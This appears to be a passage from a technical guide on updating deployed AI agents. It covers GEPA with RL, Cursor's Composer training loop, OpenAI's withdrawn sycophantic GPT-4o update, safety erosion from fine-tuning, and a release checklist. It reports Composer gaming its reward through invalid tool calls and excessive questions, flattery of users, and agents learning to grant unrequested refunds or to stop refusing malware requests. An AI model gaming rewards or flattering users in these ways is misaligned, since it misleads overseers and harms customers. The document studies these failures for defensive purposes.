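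The combined method matched RL's best accuracy in a third as many steps on predicting code output and on evidence finding, and in about 70% as many on mathematics. GEPA's own attempts increased the number of attempts per step by 18–48%, but the total needed to match RL was still 51% lower on the first two tasks and 16% lower on mathematics. The time saving was smaller. On predicting code output, each step took 329 seconds instead of 163, so total time fell by only about a third. If steps also took twice as long in mathematics, the combined method would be slower overall. Revising prompts less often or reusing GEPA's attempts would reduce this overhead.

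Final accuracy was also higher than with RL alone, at 43.7% compared with 41.4% on code and 22.9% compared with 19.7% on evidence finding. Optimising the prompt once and then running RL gave 41.5% and 19.3%, about the same as RL alone, so the benefit seems to come from revising the prompt as the model changes.

The evidence that the combined method reduces forgetting is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. At equal accuracy, its KL(trained‖original) was up to 70% lower than RL's, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of less forgetting. But this smaller drift brought no measurable improvement in retention. In their three-task sequence (evidence finding, code and physics), plain RL already kept its first skill, and every method finished with 44–46% on evidence finding. Accuracy on tasks outside the training was also similar for the combined method and RL.

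The combined method did preserve the ability to learn. On code, where plain RL had stalled at 20.4%, it reached 40.6%. RL with a prompt optimised only once, at the start of each task, reached 34.2%, so most of the gain was possible with less compute. In another test, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics with each method, then used ordinary RL to teach them evidence finding. The model first trained with plain RL fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there, while the model first trained with the combined method learned nearly as well as a fresh one. A single earlier task was enough to cause the loss of plasticity that a retailer would fear after many rounds of updates.

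One drawback is that the new weights depend on their prompts. On code, the jointly trained model scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it, whereas the RL model scored 38.1% with no optimised prompt. A developer therefore has to store, test and restore the weights and prompts together. The prompts also grow. The one for code started as four sentences and became a checklist of several hundred words, mostly warnings against particular mistakes, which the model still has to process in every call.

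### Choosing where a lesson belongs

Text is the better place for facts and policies that may change. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, someone can edit one line, check it and undo it if necessary. Text is also better for a customer's preferences, rules that staff need to inspect, and lessons the agent seldom needs and can look up. It is the only option when the developer can't change the model's weights.

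New weights make more sense for a skill that the agent uses in nearly every conversation and that is hard to put into words, such as judging when it has searched enough. In Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics experiment, almost all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. But they had built the model themselves and it followed instructions poorly, so a different model might have gained more from its prompts.

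Starting with text is usually sensible because a failed prompt wastes a few GPU-hours, while a failed RL run wastes hundreds. A prompt can also get RL started on a task where every attempt would otherwise fail. On a difficult path-finding puzzle, plain RL earned almost no reward for about 250 steps, but with GEPA the model began to succeed after about 50.

Once a lesson has proved useful and the number of calls has passed the break-even point, the developer can move it into the weights by self-distillation, with the lesson in the teacher's prompt. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on evidence finding. The student did better than the original model given an optimised prompt, but worse than the model whose prompts and weights were both optimised using rewards.

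## Testing and releasing an updated agent

After training a new checkpoint, a developer has to decide whether to release it to customers. Cursor can make that decision almost five times a day for Composer, the model in its coding tool.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained Composer in simulated coding environments. According to Jackson and colleagues, simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. In March 2026 they described how Cursor now also trains the model on the reactions of real users:

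1. Software in the coding tool records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. A data pipeline collects billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint and turns the responses into rewards.
3. Training software calculates new values for the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

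The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. It can be this short because users usually respond to an edit within an hour. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. The retailer's agent generates about 0.8 billion tokens a day and would need several days to collect a batch that large. It would also have to wait longer for some results, since a customer may dispute a refund weeks later.

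Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. Changes this small take a lot of data to confirm. If 10% of conversations originally led to a dissatisfied follow-up, and the 3.13% is a relative fall (to 9.69%), reliably detecting it would take about 142,000 conversations with each version, or nearly three days of the retailer's traffic. A five-hour cycle is therefore too short for the retailer to measure the benefit of each update separately.

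Cursor also doesn't publish what an update costs or how it affects abilities unrelated to coding. Its regression tests may catch large losses, but Cursor releases almost five updates a day, so small undetected losses could add up within a week.

### Two flaws in Composer's reward

Composer twice found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, such as commands to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid call, so these attempts could not earn a negative reward. Training made failed attempts with valid calls less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, so invalid calls became relatively more common on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

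The second flaw was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could be penalized for a risky edit but not for a clarifying question. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Composer began asking questions instead of editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

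The retailer could create the same problem by excluding conversations that go to a human from the training data. The agent might then learn to hand over every difficult complaint. Its success rate on the remaining conversations would rise, so the developer needs to track the number of handovers separately.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when the agent doesn't help. This is plausible for code, because users can see whether it runs. The argument is weaker when users like a response that is bad for them.

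### The update OpenAI withdrew

That happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, the company judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

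| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

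The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, both the training and the test will favour agreement, and a larger test sample will not remove that bias. The retailer would make the same mistake if it trained its agent on customer satisfaction and then used satisfaction to decide whether to release it.

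OpenAI started the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

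### What other developers say about changing released models

Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, the name a customer's software uses to request a model. An updated version gets a new ID. OpenAI also keeps models fixed for customers who use its programming interface, apart from rare bug fixes. But it sometimes updates a model in ChatGPT without renaming it, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

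The evidence on xAI is weaker. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post that relays claims by Elon Musk, describes weekly improvements based on real-world use. It doesn't specify whether xAI changes the weights, the prompts or something else.

None of these accounts includes figures for forgetting or for the compute an update uses. Anthropic's policy leaves open whether Anthropic trains later models on the experience of earlier ones. A fixed model is useful to a company that builds an agent on it, because the company's saved test results remain valid until it chooses to switch models.

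### Safety can decline while ability improves

A model's refusals and precautions are learned, so new training can damage them as it can any other skill. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies in which even harmless examples from standard instruction datasets weakened safety. One proposed reason is that safety depends on a small share of the weights.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared how SFT and RL affect safety. They gave models 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts before and after training on mathematics or code, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of answers judged harmful rose by 24.75 percentage points with SFT and fell by 3.2 points with RL. Cho and colleagues conclude that RL with checkable rewards maintains safety.

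The results for individual models are less reassuring. The next table combines the five sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
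| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The average improvement with RL comes entirely from the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers most of the time before training. The other four RL models all became slightly worse, and the 4-point rise in the largest one is unlikely to be chance. RL still did far less damage than SFT, but the comparison isn't fully matched because other groups trained the SFT models on different data.

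The s1.1 model also shows why ability tests can't replace safety tests. In the comparison by Harmon and colleagues, it learned to answer more test items than it forgot. But it gave harmful answers more than four times as often as the model it was trained from.

### When a shortcut earns more reward

Cho and colleagues show mathematically when RL should leave a model's safety unchanged. In their analysis, the more often a way of answering succeeds, the more training raises its probability. The balance between safe and unsafe ways of answering therefore stays the same if both succeed equally often, and shifts towards the unsafe ways if those succeed more often.

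Suppose the retailer's agent verifies a customer's identity in 90% of attempts and skips the check in the other 10%. If both approaches resolve half the complaints, training on the successes keeps the ratio at nine to one. But customers sometimes give up during the check. If the agent resolves 50% of complaints with the check and 80% without it, the new share of attempts with a check is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 85%

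Each further round multiplies the odds that the agent checks identity by 0.5/0.8. After five rounds, it checks in only 46% of attempts, even though no training example included an instruction to stop. The developer can prevent this by counting an attempt without a check as a failure, but only after noticing that the reward doesn't depend on the check.

### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks and earns rewards for solving them. The tests included HarmBench, which contains 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code.

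| Starting model | Safe on HarmBench, before | After | Refused on RedCode-Gen, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 malware requests to refusing one. The training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, but they rewarded the model for writing code and never for refusing to. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps when the researchers repeated the training and tested the 7-billion-weight models every ten steps.

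These models had little safety training to begin with, so the figures may not apply to a commercial assistant. The researchers also tested SEAgent, which had trained itself to operate a computer. Its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% before the training to 55.3% after it. For example, after the training it carried out a request it had previously refused, to insert a frightening picture into a video meant to scare viewers on social media.

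A short round of safety training partly repaired the damage, raising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% originally. The improvement amounts to 13 of the 400 requests, so its exact size is uncertain.

Agents whose weights stay fixed need safety tests too. Shao, Ren and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B a memory of strategies from ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the rate to 66.9%.

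In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent stored its past actions and the ratings they received. It behaved well for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its rate of unsafe responses had risen sharply. The experiment used only ten test questions, but the agent's situation is close to the retailer's. The result shows that a single conversation can cause damage between two scheduled tests.

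### Preparing a model for later training

Most protection methods apply while the model learns the new task. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the earlier training, so that the behaviour it teaches can better survive whatever comes next. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), assumes that later training will keep the model within some distance ρ of its starting point, measured by KL(later‖current). It then maximises the lowest average reward that any model within that distance could have. In practice, it replaces the average reward in GRPO with

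robust reward = −λ × log(average of exp(−reward / λ))

A small λ gives more weight to bad answers, and a very large one brings back ordinary GRPO.

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns a reward of 1 on 80% of attempts and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8, so GRPO treats them as equally good. With λ = 0.2, the robust reward is 0.8 for the first model and only 0.32 for the second. The second model is riskier because later training can easily make the bad answers it already gives more common. Raising their share from 20% to 50% takes a KL(later‖current) of 0.22, whereas raising it from 1% to 50% would take 1.61.

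The clearest results come from mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO or FRPO until it solved about 73% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. They then trained each version on 25,000 programming examples, using SFT with a LoRA adapter.

| Earlier training | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
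| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

With λ = 2, the model lost 8.5 points instead of 30.7 and learned programming equally well. The scores after programming training are averages over three runs, which differed by only a few points.

To make Mistral and Qwen models safer, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained them on 1,000 harmful prompts, plus 1,000 harmless ones to discourage them from refusing everything. They then trained the models on general instructions or school mathematics. Afterwards, the FRPO versions refused more harmful requests than the GRPO versions. The Mistral versions learned the mathematics about equally well, scoring 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. When the later training used RL to make answers more helpful, the settings that best preserved safety gave slightly less helpful answers.

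The best λ depends on how much the rewards vary. The researchers estimate it as the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ), which gave roughly the right value in both experiments. They report that FRPO takes no more computation than GRPO. Replaying 5% of the safety prompts with new answers from the model improved retention further.

If a model's earlier training is already finished, FRPO can help only if the developer trains the behaviour again. The retailer could use it to teach the agent to protect customers' addresses before the weekly updates begin. But the experiments cover only one later round of training. Fifty rounds could move the model much further than the method assumes, so each update would still need a safety test.

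### A release procedure

Shao, Ren and colleagues recommend safety tests before every change, a permanent log of changes, a tested way to restore an earlier version, and human approval for high-stakes actions. The following procedure for the retailer combines their checklist with the experience of Cursor and OpenAI. Its numbers are starting points.

1. **Freeze the old-task tests.** The developer fixes the items, prompts, tools and scoring rules before the first update, with about 2,000 items for each important ability. New items go into a separate set, so that results from different months remain comparable.

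2. **Keep a second set of tests hidden from training.** Nobody uses these items to train the model, choose settings or pick a checkpoint. They also need a different measure from the reward. For each part of the reward, the developer looks for the easiest way to earn it without helping the customer, such as an unrequested refund, and writes tests for that behaviour. Staff also talk to the agent and can block a release.

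3. **Set the limits in advance.** "No significant regression" is a weak standard, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. It is safer to require that the whole 95% interval for the change lies above a fixed limit. With 2,000 items and a tenth of the results changing, the interval extends about 1.4 points either way. A limit of −3 points would wrongly reject a harmless update about 1% of the time for each ability. A limit of −2 would reject it about 19% of the time, so a stricter limit needs more items.

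4. **Release to a few customers first.** The new version handles 5% of conversations for a day, with each customer assigned to one version throughout. If 12% of conversations normally go to a human, those 5,000 conversations are enough to detect a rise of about 1.3 points. Large refunds still need human approval. If nothing goes wrong, the share rises to 25% and then to everyone.

5. **Keep the previous version ready to run.** This includes its weights, prompts, memory and tool settings. The developer practises the switch before it is needed.

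6. **Write down the conditions for rollback.** Software can switch versions automatically when a measure crosses its limit, and a named member of staff can do so at any time. Conversations from a withdrawn version stay out of the next training round until someone has checked them.

The limits might look like this:

| Measure | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Old abilities | 95% interval above −3 points, compared with the original release | Repeat the tests after any change to prompts or tools |
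| Revealing another customer's address | No failures in 3,000 attempts to obtain one | Roll back after one confirmed case |
| Unrequested refunds | No more than the current version on the hidden tests | Roll back if the rate rises by a fifth |
| Handovers to a human | No more than 1 point above the current version | Roll back if the rate rises by 2 points |

Even a perfect result on the address test leaves some risk. With no failures in 3,000 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and real attackers may use methods the test doesn't cover.

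Suppose an updated agent resolves 4% more parcel complaints than the old version and passes every test. On its first day, it hands 15% of its conversations to a human, compared with 12% for the old version. The software restores the old version for the 5% of customers who had the new one. The developer finds that the training data left out conversations that were handed to a human, adds them as failures, and repeats the training round from the last accepted checkpoint. The developer also adds new items to the handover test, because the old ones failed to predict the problem.
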